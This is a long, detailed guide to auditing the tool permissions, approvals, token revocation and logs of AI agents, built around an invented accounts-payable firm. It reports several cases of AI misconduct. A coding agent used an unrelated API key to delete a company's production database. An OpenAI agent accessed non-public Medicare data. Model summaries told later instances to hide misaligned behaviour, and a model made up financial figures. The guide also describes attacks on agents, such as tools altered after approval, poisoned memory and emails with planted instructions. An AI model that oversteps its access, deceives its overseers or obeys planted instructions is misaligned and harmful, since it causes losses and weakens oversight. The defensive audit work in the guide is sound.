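|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.8% |
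| 2 | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 12.6% |

The upper limit is about twice the 5% tolerance, so the sample doesn't show that the control worked well enough. It also doesn't prove that the true rate exceeds 5%. The formula assumes a very large population. An exact calculation for a population of 300 requests gives an upper limit of 28 failures, or 9.3%, which is still above the tolerance.

If the auditor had chosen a sample of 124 at the start, two exceptions would have been just within the tolerance by the same formula. As with the test calls, the auditor can't discard the exceptions or keep adding requests until the result looks acceptable.

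Testing all 300 requests is better, because the population is small, each item is worth more than $5,000, and the sample was inconclusive. Software can compare the approver, vendor, amount and times for every request, so people need to read only the approval screens and the mismatches. If reading one screen takes five minutes, the 241 requests outside the sample will take about 20 hours. Testing everything from the start would also have made sense if a single bad payment could cause a serious loss, or if the auditor suspected a fault that affected only a few requests, such as those from one approver or one week.

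A full test gives an exact count of exceptions instead of an upper limit. If the test found 12 exceptions, the failure rate would be 4%, within the agreed tolerance. The auditor would still list all 12 payments, because together they would have moved more than $60,000 without valid approval.

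## Checking changes, expiry and withdrawal

Unlike an approval for a single payment, an agent's authorisation to use a tool can last for years, and the facts that justified it may change in that time. The auditor therefore checks whether each authorisation was still justified on the days when the agent used the tool.

In January, the invented firm let its accounts-payable agent read email from strangers. At the time, the agent could draft payments but not release them. From 20 April it could release them too, so a misleading email could lead directly to a loss. The inbox tool had not changed, but the firm had approved it on the assumption that the agent could not release payments.

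Instructions can also remain in effect after the reason for them has ended. Many harnesses keep a memory, notes saved in one session and given to the model in later ones. Suppose a clerk tells the agent in February to pay one supplier without a purchase order while the ordering system is down. If the harness saves the instruction and nobody deletes it, the agent may still follow it in June. The auditor should read the memory store, identify any text that works as a permission, and find out who wrote it, when, and whether it still applies. A note that came from a supplier's email is more serious, because an instruction planted in the email could influence every later session.

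### Which changes need fresh approval

SP 800-53 lets each organisation choose which changes to control, so the auditor first looks for the organisation's own list. Surapani and colleagues suggest some changes to include. They would require fresh approval or a new scope when an agent gains a tool, a tool's schema changes, or the agent delegates to a sub-agent. Their reasons to withdraw authority include a change of prompt or model, a finished task, a leaked credential and poisoned memory.

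If every change needs approval, approvers will stop reading the requests. A reasonable rule is to require fresh approval when a change extends what the agent can do, alters the model or logic that selects its tool calls, or removes the person responsible for the agent. Other changes need only a dated record.

| Change | What the firm should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The task ends | Withdraw the grant | The grant no longer has a purpose |
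| The owner leaves | Have a new owner approve the grants, or suspend the agent | Nobody answers for the agent |
| The agent gains a tool | Approve the new combination of tools | An old tool may have become dangerous |
| A tool accepts a new destination, account or command | Approve the tool again | The existing limits may not cover it |
| A tool's description changes | Have a person read it, and approve the tool again if it moves money or sends data | The model uses the description to choose tools |
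| The model or system prompt changes | Repeat the tests and approve the result | The agent may use the same permissions differently |
| A tool loses an option | Record the change | The agent can do less than before |
| A new key with the same permissions replaces an old one | Record the change and check that the old key no longer works | The agent's authority stays the same |

### Tools that change after approval

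In a rug pull, a tool's provider maliciously changes it after users have approved it. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0" that later starts searching the user's documents for financial keywords and uploading them. Its name and version number stay the same, so the client software doesn't ask for approval again. *MCP-38* (2026) adds that a provider can redirect a tool to another server, change the code behind the same interface, or make a series of small changes that each look harmless. An attacker can also compromise a software package the tool depends on.

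Updates made in good faith can also widen a grant. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes an update to Desktop Commander, a server that lets agents run commands. Its command tool used to accept a command and a time limit. The next version also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a rule written to restrict commands in one shell might not restrict them in another.

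Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers from January 2025 to September 2026. They found 1,197 changes to a tool's input schema, of which 580 left every old call valid. Of these, 412 still gave calls some new freedom, and at least 76 added or widened an argument that controls where an action goes, what it affects or how it runs. A few servers accounted for most of the 76, so the study shows that such changes happen but not how common they are.

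The researchers also checked whether eight products, including developer kits and agent applications, ask for approval again when a tool's schema widens. Six did not. The researchers couldn't determine what the other two do, and their documentation doesn't mention such a check. An auditor should therefore assume that a firm has no protection against widened tools unless the firm can demonstrate it.

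### Pinning the reviewed version

Pinning means fixing an approval to one exact version. For a tool, the firm saves and hashes the name, description and schema that the approver reviewed. The harness computes the hash again whenever it receives a list of tools. If the hash differs, the harness withholds the tool until a person has seen and approved the change. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends this check and points out that package managers already pin software in a similar way.

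The drawback is the number of questions. Ameur and colleagues counted how often four rules would have asked for approval again across their sample.

| When the rule asks | Requests | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the tool's definition changes | 2,004 | Changes in behaviour behind the same definition |
| The schema changes | 1,197 | The same, and new descriptions |
| Old calls might stop working | 617 | The same, and the 412 changes that gave calls new freedom |
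| The schema might allow something new (SchemaCaps) | 645 | Changes in behaviour, new descriptions, and changes that only narrow the schema |

SchemaCaps requests approval about a third as often as full pinning, but the paper warns that 645 requests in 21 months still invite people to approve without reading. A firm with many low-risk tools could reasonably accept that trade-off. The accounts-payable agent has only eight tools, so the firm can handle the extra requests from pinning the full definitions of those that move money, send email or change records.

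None of the four rules detects a change in a tool's behaviour if its definition stays the same. If the tool runs on the firm's own computers, the firm can also pin the code and its dependencies. The firm can't inspect a remote server's code, but it can send the same test calls every day, compare the results, and require the supplier by contract to announce changes.

For January to June, the auditor compares each saved list of tools with the definitions the approver reviewed. If the firm saved no lists, the installed package versions are the next best evidence.

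### Whether a new model needs approval

A model update doesn't change an agent's permissions. The payment service accepts the same credential for the same operations and, if it enforces the $5,000 limit, holds the same payments. Requiring new approval for every update would delay improvements, including better resistance to attack. A firm also can't keep an old version after its provider withdraws it.

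A new model may use the same permissions differently. In the OverAct tests of unnecessary tool calls, DeepSeek-v4-Pro called about twice as many tools as DeepSeek-v3 for the same requests. An agent switched from v3 to v4-Pro would have started using access that its permissions had always allowed.

A new model can also expose a fault in the harness. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that when a model requests several actions at once and one needs approval, five agent frameworks can carry out the others while waiting for approval. On the same ten tasks, GPT-4o combined an action that needed approval with another call in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. Replacing one model with the other would change how often the fault could take effect, even with no change to the framework.

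How much a new model matters depends on the controls. Results from testing a fixed limit in the payment service still apply after the model changes, but results that depended on the old model's behaviour don't. The accounts-payable firm has no limit on total payments, and its agent can change bank accounts, so the firm has been relying heavily on the model's behaviour. The firm should approve each new model version before use. The approver can concentrate on the new model's test results without reopening the approval of all eight tools.

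The firm can test an update by replaying past invoices through the old and new versions in a copy of the system, with some forged invoices and misleading emails added. It then compares the tools, accounts and amounts each version chooses, and whether each version stops when something is wrong. Each version needs several runs, because with only one the firm could mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the update.

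### Expiry by clock and by task

A permission can expire at a fixed time or when its task ends. A fixed time is easier to enforce because the service needs only the token and the current time. Expiry by task requires a signal to the service that the task has finished.

A token can outlast the task it was issued for, or expire before the task is finished. If the agent finishes an invoice at 9:04 and its token is valid until 9:30, the token remains usable for 26 minutes after it is needed. If the agent has to wait three days for a delivery, the harness may renew the token repeatedly, and may keep renewing it after somebody cancels the order. NIST says that the credentials of short-lived agents should be just as short-lived, and has released draft guidance on managing tokens, NISTIR 8587.

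A withdrawn token can also keep working until it expires if the payment service checks only the expiry time and not whether the authorisation server still treats the token as valid. If the firm withdraws a token that has 15 minutes left, an agent making 20 calls a minute can make up to 300 more calls, compared with the roughly 220 that the accounts-payable agent normally makes in a whole day.

| Limit on the token | Most calls after withdrawal, at 20 a minute |
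|---|---|
| One hour | 1,200 |
| 15 minutes | 300 |
| One minute | 20 |
| Ten operations | 10 |

Shorter-lived tokens mean more requests to the authorisation server, and the agent stops working if that server fails. A limit on the number of operations works better for a fast agent, because it caps the agent's operations however fast it works. None of these limits helps if the agent can still obtain new tokens, so the firm has to withdraw the refresh token as well.

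### Reviews that become renewals

In a periodic access review, a reviewer goes through existing permissions and decides which to keep. The reviewer has an incentive to keep them all, because removing a necessary permission may stop the next payment run, and the reviewer will hear about it the same day, whereas an unnecessary permission may cause no trouble for years. Approving everything is also the least work if the review form shows only a list of names with "keep" already selected.

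The auditor can look for signs that reviewers approved permissions without properly checking them, such as a series of reviews that never removed anything or a reviewer who approved hundreds of permissions within a few minutes. A better test is to look at permissions that should have been removed. For example, the accounts-payable agent's payment credential allows 11 operations that the agent neither needed nor used between January and June. If a review late in that period kept them, the auditor asks the reviewer why.

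If each grant has an end date, the permission lapses unless somebody renews it. The renewal request should show the task, recent use and any change of tool or model since the last approval. People may still renew out of habit, so the auditor should test renewals in the same way as new approvals.

### Testing a withdrawal

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the effect of withdrawing a grant depends on how far an operation has progressed. Withdrawal can block future reads, but the agent keeps the data it has already stored. Once the agent has submitted a request, only the service that received it can stop it. Access controls cannot recall information that has reached someone else.

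Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, argue that an acknowledged cancellation shows only that a system received the request, the end of a process only that one program stopped, and a revoked token only that one token no longer works. A queued payment could still go through after all three of these common signs of success. In their simulated tests, a scheduled action still took effect in the three runs that only cancelled the task or withdrew authority at its source. It failed in the two runs where the receiving service also blocked the old authority.

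The auditor can test this in a copy of the accounts-payable system:

1. Start a session in which the agent reads a vendor record, gives a child agent its own token and schedules a payment for later. Put a copy of the agent's credential in a separate program.
2. Withdraw the agent's permission to release payments, using the firm's emergency procedure, and note the exact time.
3. Make the five checks below and record the last call that the payment service accepts.
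4. Repeat the checks after the tokens should have expired, in case the harness has renewed them.
5. Check that people and agents with separate permission can still work.

| What may survive | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The running session | Request another release in the same session | The payment goes through |
| Child agents | Request a release with the child's token | The payment goes through |
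| Cached data | Search memory, files and saved tool lists | Bank details remain, or the harness still offers the tool |
| Queued calls | Wait for the scheduled payment | The payment goes out |
| Copied keys | Use the copied credential from the other program | The payment service accepts it |

Withdrawing permission from child agents is difficult because their tokens may work without any contact with the authorisation server. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls withdrawal along such chains largely unsolved, though the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol for sending security notices between systems, can spread notice of a withdrawal faster. *VERA* (2026) points out that cutting off everything below one agent may disable a shared agent that also has permission from someone else, and may miss agents run by other organisations. The fifth step checks whether any shared agents were wrongly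 disabled.

Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, client software may reuse a cached list of tools until the server's time limit passes, which is five minutes in the documentation's example. The harness may therefore keep offering a withdrawn tool until then, which is harmless if the service refuses the call.

The auditor can't rely on a "cancelled" message to show that a queued call was stopped. In each of the six frameworks that Khan tested, at least one set-up let an action take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Some also let actions finish after reporting a timeout. The tests used small programs without a model, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. *Airlock* (2026) also notes that under MCP, the receiver of a cancellation may ignore it.

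A forgotten API key can be dangerous even if its owner never uses it again. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* describes an incident at PocketOS in April 2026. A coding agent in a test environment ran into a credential error, found an API key unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the company's production database and backups in nine seconds.

The auditor can't see whether work has stopped on some outside services. Zhu and Wang's method gives the result "indeterminate" in these cases, and the auditor should record the same result instead of treating a lack of evidence as a pass. Once a withdrawal is complete, the firm should mark the agent as retired and keep its records, because they are evidence of what the agent had been allowed to do.

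### Evidence that access outlasts the task

The closest measure of the problem comes from a survey by Delinea (2026), which sells software for controlling AI access. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42% of IT and security leaders in the survey said their organisations "had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended". The survey, published on 29 September, covered 2,254 of these leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 employees.

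The wording limits what can be inferred from the 42%. Firms without an automatic method might remove access by hand, and firms that have one might never have tested it. A session and a task also don't always end at the same time. Delinea's headline figure of 87% concerns a different issue, AI that reached sensitive data beyond its intended scope.

On 27 October, Delinea (2026) published a second survey, of 1,000 senior finance leaders in Britain and the United States. Among organisations using AI in critical business software, "a sizable share" had agents that kept operating after the person who deployed them had left, but the announcement gives no percentage. Access findings recurred in consecutive years for 26% of all respondents, although 95% were confident that their controls would withstand an external audit.

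Other surveys agree on the general pattern, but most also have a commercial sponsor. Cequence (2026), another security vendor, reports that two-thirds of organisations give agents broad standing permissions, which they review periodically, rarely or never. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that 33% of respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the identity company Aembit, didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the most common way to contain an agent in the same survey was to disable identities or revoke tokens, at 49%. Zhu and Wang's argument suggests that firms that do this also need to check for queued work and separate tokens.

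In a survey by the SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation that does not sell these products, 92% of organisations did not replace non-human credentials every 90 days. The figure covers credentials used by ordinary software as well as agents, and an old credential may still have a valid purpose. All these surveys rely on self-reports, so a withdrawal test at one firm is much better evidence about that firm.

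### The model change on 1 June

The accounts-payable agent's call records show a new model version from 1 June, and the auditor finds no review or approval of it. The agreed inventory test required the approved model on every day of the period, so it fails on 30 of the 181 days, or about 17%. If the work was evenly spread, the unapproved version generated about 6,600 of the 40,000 tool calls and handled about 200 of the 1,200 payments.

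The auditor then finds out how the change happened. If the configuration history shows a new version name on 1 June, someone at the firm probably changed it, and the firm needs to stop unapproved changes to the configuration. If the configuration contains an alias, the provider may have changed the version the alias points to. The firm then needs to use a fixed version name or block calls when the name in the response is unfamiliar. Both cases are still exceptions.

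Comparing May with June may show whether the agent behaved differently, for example by changing more vendor records or requesting fewer approvals. The end of the half-year could also explain a difference, so the auditor replays some of May's invoices through both versions if the provider still offers the old one. A good result would be evidence that the change did little harm, but the change would still lack approval.

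The change also affects the auditor's own tests. If the test copy ran the new model in July, any test made through the agent is evidence of how that model behaves, but provides little evidence about January to May. This limitation doesn't apply to the calls the auditor sent directly to the payment service.

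## Testing whether the records can prove authority

The auditor could date the unapproved model change to 1 June because the firm's call records contain the model's name. The log would have looked just as complete without the name, so before relying on a log, the auditor checks whether its records contain enough to trace a tool call back to a person with authority. The auditor also checks whether anyone could have altered or deleted records, or made a call without creating one.

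### One payment, two records

A record of a tool call needs nine fields. The table shows them filled in for the release of a $7,400 payment, next to a poor record of the same payment.

| Field | Good record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| User request | Request 3391 from clerk-17: pay invoice 20871 | Missing |
| Delegation chain | clerk-17, then ap-agent | svc-finance |
| Agent and model version | ap-agent, configuration 12, and the exact model version that answered | Missing |
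| Tool and arguments | Release payment: vendor 4471, account ending 902, invoice 20871, $7,400 | Payment, $7,400 |
| Policy version | Payment rules, version 6 | Missing |
| Decision | Held for approval, then allowed | Missing |
| Approval | Approval 588 by manager-4 at 09:11:40 UTC, for this vendor, account and amount | Missing |
| Result | Accepted by the payment service, with its payment number | OK |
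| Time | Requested 09:05:12 UTC, released 09:12:07 UTC, 14 May 2026 | 14 May, 9:12 |

A bookkeeper could match either record to the bank statement. But several programs and people use the svc-finance account, so the poor record doesn't show whether the agent, a script or somebody with a copied key released the money. Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap, where the credential is valid but nobody can connect the call to a task that a person authorised. They consider such calls more dangerous than unauthenticated ones because the calls pass every formal check.

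Firms often leave the policy version out of their records. If it is included, the auditor can apply the rules in force at the time to the recorded arguments and check whether they produce the recorded decision. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that a policy layer should make and record that decision, so that the record doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

### Testing the log

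The auditor looks for missing entries by comparing the log with a list from another system. The payment service lists 1,200 releases, and each should have an entry in the harness's log. A release without one means either that the log has a gap or that something else used the credential. Reading an invoice may leave no trace in another system, so for reads the auditor relies on checking the log's sequence numbers for gaps. Those numbers cover only events that reached the logging code. Shah and Kathrotia point out that an attacker might steer an agent onto a channel that nobody logs, or flood the harness with events until its log buffer overflows.

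Two records of the same event can differ by minutes because of clock errors, or by a date because of time zones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, on 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the access to between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June. Both can be right, because 4 a.m. in eastern Australia is 18:00 UTC the day before. Comparing the same events across logs can reveal clock errors. If the payment service's log repeatedly shows a payment released four minutes before the harness requested it, the service's clock is at least four minutes behind the harness's. An approval that seems to come two minutes after its payment may therefore have come before it.

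Joining the logs is easy if the same identifiers pass through every system. Otherwise the auditor has to match on vendor, amount and time, which fails when the agent pays one supplier the same amount twice in a morning. Surapani and colleagues add that agents in the middle of a chain may discard or summarise the original task, so the last log may hold a correct identifier for a request that no system has kept.

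The auditor also lists every account that could edit or delete entries during the period, including those of administrators, the cloud account's owner, and anyone who could shorten the retention time. Shah and Kathrotia's design assumes that the agent can't write to the log, but it doesn't cover an operator who can rewrite the store. An auditor must include that operator, because the firm's staff may have the most to gain from a changed record.

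An auditor can complete a trace only while every record in it still exists. If the firm keeps payment records for seven years but approval messages for only 90 days, then by 1 July it will have deleted the approvals from before 2 April. The auditor should ask the firm early in the audit to suspend routine deletion.

### The 84 days in the Medicare case

OpenAI learnt of the 18 June access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the access and 30 days before the notification.

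This analysis is based on those dates and is not a finding by OpenAI or the government. The first 54 days passed because nobody was looking at the right record. If OpenAI had linked each run's task to the outside systems it contacted, and set an alert for any system outside the run's grant, staff might have known within hours. A later case offers some support, though it is a single incident described by the company itself. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"* reports testimony by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, that real-time monitoring had allowed the company to notify the New South Wales government of another incident within 48 hours.

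The portal's operator could also have shortened the gap by checking each day who had received non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the remaining 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts". A single linked record of the task, the model version, the times and the files returned would have sped up that work, but it wouldn't have removed the whole delay, because the company also chose to wait until it knew more. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learnt to inform affected organisations even when its information was incomplete.

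### Hash chains

A hash chain makes many alterations to a log detectable. Each record contains a hash of its own contents combined with the previous record's hash, so altering one record changes the hashes that all later records should contain. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version with a fixed starting value and a program that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch.

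A toy hash shows how this works. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the payment in dollars, and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 417.

| Record | Payment | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,200 | 417 | 417 × 31 + 3,200 = 16,127 | 127 |
| 2 | $7,400 | 127 | 127 × 31 + 7,400 = 11,337 | 337 |
| 3 | $4,900 | 337 | 337 × 31 + 4,900 = 15,347 | 347 |

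Now suppose somebody tampers with the log.

| Tampering | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Change record 2 to $7,900 | The calculation gives 837, but record 2 contains 337 |
| Also replace record 2's hash with 837 | Record 3 still gives 337 as the previous hash |
| Delete record 2 | Record 3 gives 337 as the previous hash, but record 1's hash is 127 |
| Change record 2 and recalculate every later hash | No mismatch, and the chain now ends in 847 |
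| Delete record 3 | No mismatch, and the chain now ends in 337 |

The toy function is easy to cheat because a payment of $8,400 in record 2 would also give 337. Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found two inputs with the same hash.

A better function doesn't help with the last two rows. To catch those, someone must have saved the final hash, 347, where the tamperer couldn't reach it. For this reason, *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system that runs outside the agent's machine, recommends saving the latest hash in locked storage or a public transparency log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) groups records into batches and can publish each batch's hash on a public ledger. Shah and Kathrotia report that it detected edited, deleted and reordered records in tests on synthetic workloads.

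The auditor asks for the hashes that the firm saved outside the log between January and June. If the firm built the chain in July from older records, the chain can't rule out changes made before July.

Even an intact hash chain can't reveal an event that was never logged, such as a payment that a script releases without going through the harness. A hash also can't show whether an entry was true when it was logged, so the auditor still has to compare the log with the payment service's records.

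### Following "acted on behalf of"

An unaltered log can still list events without showing how they are connected. A provenance graph records what led to what. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, publishes PROV, a vocabulary for such graphs. PROV has three kinds of item: entities, such as an invoice; activities, such as releasing a payment; and agents, a term that in PROV includes people and organisations as well as software.

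For the $7,400 payment, the graph might contain these relations:

- The release used invoice 20871 and the record for vendor 4471.
- The payment was generated by the release.
- The release was associated with ap-agent.
- ap-agent acted on behalf of clerk-17.

The last relation, "actedOnBehalfOf" in PROV, records one step of delegation. If a second agent had released the payment, it would have acted on behalf of ap-agent, which acted on behalf of clerk-17. Surapani and colleagues observe that following these relations to the end gives the whole delegation chain. The harness should tie each relation to a particular task, because one agent may act for several clerks.

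The auditor should also use the other relations to trace the content behind the payment. PROV's "wasDerivedFrom" could link the bank account number to the vendor record, and an earlier version of that record to a supplier's email.

These graphs grow quickly. Surapani and colleagues describe workflows with dozens of calls and thousands of retrieved documents, and suggest keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest.

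### What a signature proves

Some systems have each principal in the chain sign its part with a private key. Non-repudiation means that a party can't credibly deny what it did. Surapani and colleagues divide it into two claims. A signature can prove that whoever held the key signed a particular text, but not that a person understood and intended the result.

Suppose clerk-17 signs a request to "pay today's invoices", and the agent pays a forged one. Every signature is valid, but none covers the model's later choice of which invoices to pay. The clerk's signature also doesn't prove that the clerk was present, since a thief with the key, or an agent that could use it, would produce an identical one.

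Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography won't close this gap. They suggest asking a person to approve consequential actions, or proving formally that an action falls within the original instruction. Human approval is practical for payments. Signing a screen that shows the vendor, account and amount leaves much less to interpret than an instruction to "pay today's invoices", although the manager may have signed without reading it.

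A model's explanation is weaker evidence than a signature, because it may repeat a false claim from an attacker's email or misdescribe what the model did. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI disclosed that several model instances in training had written summaries that included instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user. In another incident, a model couldn't find some earnings figures, so it made them up and attributed them to the source the user had asked for. An auditor can still use an explanation as a lead, for example to find the email the model relied on.

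### Recording what moves between an agent's memories

Most agent logs record prompts and tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia's November 2026 paper argues that many failures happen elsewhere, when the harness moves information from one store to another. They divide an agent's information into four stores: the working context that the model reads, the history of the session, the memory that lasts between sessions, and the outside environment. Information moves between them in eight ways, which they call state transfers:

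- Observation brings in a web page, an email or a tool's result.
- Context assembly loads instructions, tool definitions and saved memories.
- Compaction replaces older text with a summary.
- A memory write saves something for later sessions.
- Consolidation merges saved memories.
- An action changes the environment.
- Rollback returns the agent to an earlier state.
- Delegation passes work to another agent.

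A transfer can let in unchecked content, lose something in rewriting, or restore an earlier state only partly. For example, the February instruction allowed one supplier to be paid without a purchase order "while the ordering system is down", and the harness may drop that condition when it merges the note with others. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which consolidation dropped the limits on a claim in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with its source's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

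In their design, the harness writes a hash-chained record at every transfer, including the source and trust level of what moved. They tested it on 240 sequences of steps, half harmless and half with a planted fault, such as a lost constraint or a reused approval. They compared it with OpenTelemetry, a common standard for tracing software, and with a log of only tool calls. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

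| Log | Faulty runs detected, of 120 | Harmless runs flagged, of 120 | Faults traced to the right step, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | 28 | 42 | 13 |
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| State transfers, fixed checks | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| State transfers, fixed and model-based checks | 118 | 0 | 118 |

Removing the fields that record where content came from reduced the number of correctly traced faults from 118 to 58. Removing the authorisation and server-state fields reduced it less, to 78.

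The test favours the design, because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that their records describe. They acknowledge that live models in production still need broader testing. The results are good evidence that a log of tool calls misses these faults, but much weaker evidence that the new records would catch 98% of faults in a working firm.

The advice to store authorisation outside the conversation doesn't depend on those percentages. Suppose a manager approves the $7,400 payment in the conversation, the agent releases it, and the harness then crashes and rolls back to the moment before the release. The approval is still in the transcript, but the record of the payment isn't, so the agent pays again. A single-use token doesn't prevent this, because each retry can obtain another one. The firm needs to keep an approval record in a store that the agent can't change. The record should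 allow one use and count the uses. After the crash, the count is still one, so the payment service refuses the second release.

Compaction can also delete a limit from the conversation, and an attacker's email can add a false approval to it. A store outside the conversation avoids both problems and gives the auditor records that transcripts often lack. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs and found that the logs rarely contained approvals and never timestamps. With those fields missing, a general set of rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

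### Privacy and cost

Text records take up little space. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so one for each of the accounts-payable agent's 40,000 calls would fill about 21 megabytes. Writing a record usually took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Full transcripts take up more space, and an agent that works from screenshots can produce gigabytes in a thousand transfers. Reviewing logs can cost far more than storing them. According to Information Age, OpenAI said in the week before the Australian hearing that it was spending over US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents.

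Privacy is a stronger reason to limit what is logged. A complete log of the accounts-payable agent would contain bank details, suppliers' emails and perhaps live tokens, which makes it worth stealing. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers with keyed hashes, which outsiders can't reproduce without a secret key, and keeping the full text in a restricted or encrypted store. An ordinary hash of an account number would give less protection, because an attacker could hash every possible number and look for a match.

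Deleting old data doesn't have to break a hash chain. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the hashes cover a fingerprint of the content, not the encrypted content. The firm can erase the content after a set period, and the chain still proves that a decision took place and what it was. The auditor can then no longer read the arguments, so for payments the firm should keep the content at least until the audit ends. If any session text has passed into the agent's memory, the firm needs to keep that text for as long as the memory exists, or nobody will be able to trace a saved instruction to its source.

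The firm also can't expect the model's provider to keep a copy of the records. OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention* describes a scheme in which OpenAI sees only the category and severity of a safety alert unless the customer shares more. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that Anthropic requires 30 days of storage for certain models, which would be too short for an auditor asking in July about February.

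Infosecurity Magazine suggests matching the amount of logging to the risk. For the accounts-payable agent, that means full records of payments, vendor changes and sent emails. Records of reads can be shorter, but the firm should still keep them, because the email that misled the agent will appear in the log only as a read. A source, a time and a keyed hash in that record would let the auditor find the original email in the mailbox.

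### Following 25 payments backwards

The auditor draws 25 payments at random from the payment service's list of 1,200 and follows each one back:

1. Use the call identifier in the payment service's entry to find the tool call in the harness's log.
2. Use the session number in that log to find the task.
3. Find out who or what started the task.
4. If it was another agent, repeat the steps in that agent's log until they lead to a person.

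Of the 25, 18 lead to a named person's request, or 72%. The other seven stop earlier.

| Broken link | Payments | What the auditor found |
|---|---|---|
| From payment to tool call | 2 | The payment service recorded only svc-finance, and more than one call fits the amount and time |
| From tool call to task | 1 | The harness restarted and gave the session a new number |
| From one agent to another | 1 | Another agent passed on the work, and its log doesn't name the person it was working for |
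| From task to person | 3 | A nightly schedule started the task, and nobody recorded who had set it up |

The agreed logging test requires every release to have a log entry that names the task-setter, so all seven are exceptions. These exceptions don't show that anyone stole money, and the auditor can still check each payment against its invoice. For the two svc-finance payments, the auditor also has to find out what else uses that account.

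With a sample of only 25 payments, the estimate for all 1,200 is rough. A 90% confidence interval for the share that can't be traced runs from about 14% to 46%. Even the lower end would mean more than 160 untraceable payments.

Recording an owner for each schedule would have repaired three of the seven traces and raised the result to 21 of 25, or 84%. Adding the call identifier to every payment would have repaired two more and raised the result to 92%. Both are small changes to the software, but they help only with future payments.

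The 18 successful traces prove that a named person asked for the work, but not that the agent was allowed to do it. The agent released 84 of the 1,200 payments before anyone had approved its release tool. A random sample of 25 would include about two of these on average, and both could still trace to a clerk's request.

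## Rating the findings and stating what the audit supports

The auditor has found seven payments with no traceable requester and 84 that the agent released before anyone approved its release tool. These counts don't show which fault the firm should fix first, so the auditor rates each finding by what the fault could have led to, how likely that was, whether another control would have caught it, and how long the fault lasted.

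The change vendor record tool could have sent a supplier's money to a thief. The danger was realistic because the agent reads mail from anybody, and a convincing email might have been enough to make it change the supplier's account. Until 20 April, somebody else had to release the money and might have noticed the new account. After that, the agent could both change the account and release the money, and payments of $5,000 or less needed no approval. The tool was live without approval for 120 days.

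### Potential harm and actual harm

Suppose the auditor phones every supplier whose bank details the agent changed and finds that all the accounts are genuine. Managers may ask for a lower rating because the firm lost nothing. The auditor should refuse, since the firm's controls weren't the reason no theft happened in those 120 days.

*AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing financial controls at companies listed in the United States, applies the same principle. Severity depends on how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large that error could be, whether or not one has occurred. Auditors also can't conclude that a control works just because they found no errors.

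An actual loss can raise a rating, because it may show that the firm's other controls also missed the problem. The auditor should report potential and actual harm in separate sentences, so that readers don't mistake a possible loss for one that occurred.

### The grades used in financial audits

The PCAOB's standard has three grades. The audit committee in the table is the group of directors who oversee the company's accounts and its auditors.

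| Grade | Meaning | Whom the auditor tells in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control's design or operation doesn't allow staff, in their normal work, to prevent or detect errors in the accounts in time | Management |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting to know about | Management and the audit committee |
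| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a material error in time | Management and the audit committee |

An error is material if it is large or important enough to matter to investors. A "reasonable possibility" means more than a remote chance, and the auditor doesn't have to estimate a percentage. One material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion, in which the auditor states that the company's controls over financial reporting are not effective.

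These grades formally apply only to controls over financial reporting. By definition, those controls include assurance that the company spends money only as its managers and directors have authorised, so they cover an agent that pays suppliers. The grades would not suit an agent that reveals staff salaries, because it could do serious harm without causing any error in the accounts. The firm needs its own scale for such agents, and needs to agree the definitions with the auditor before testing.

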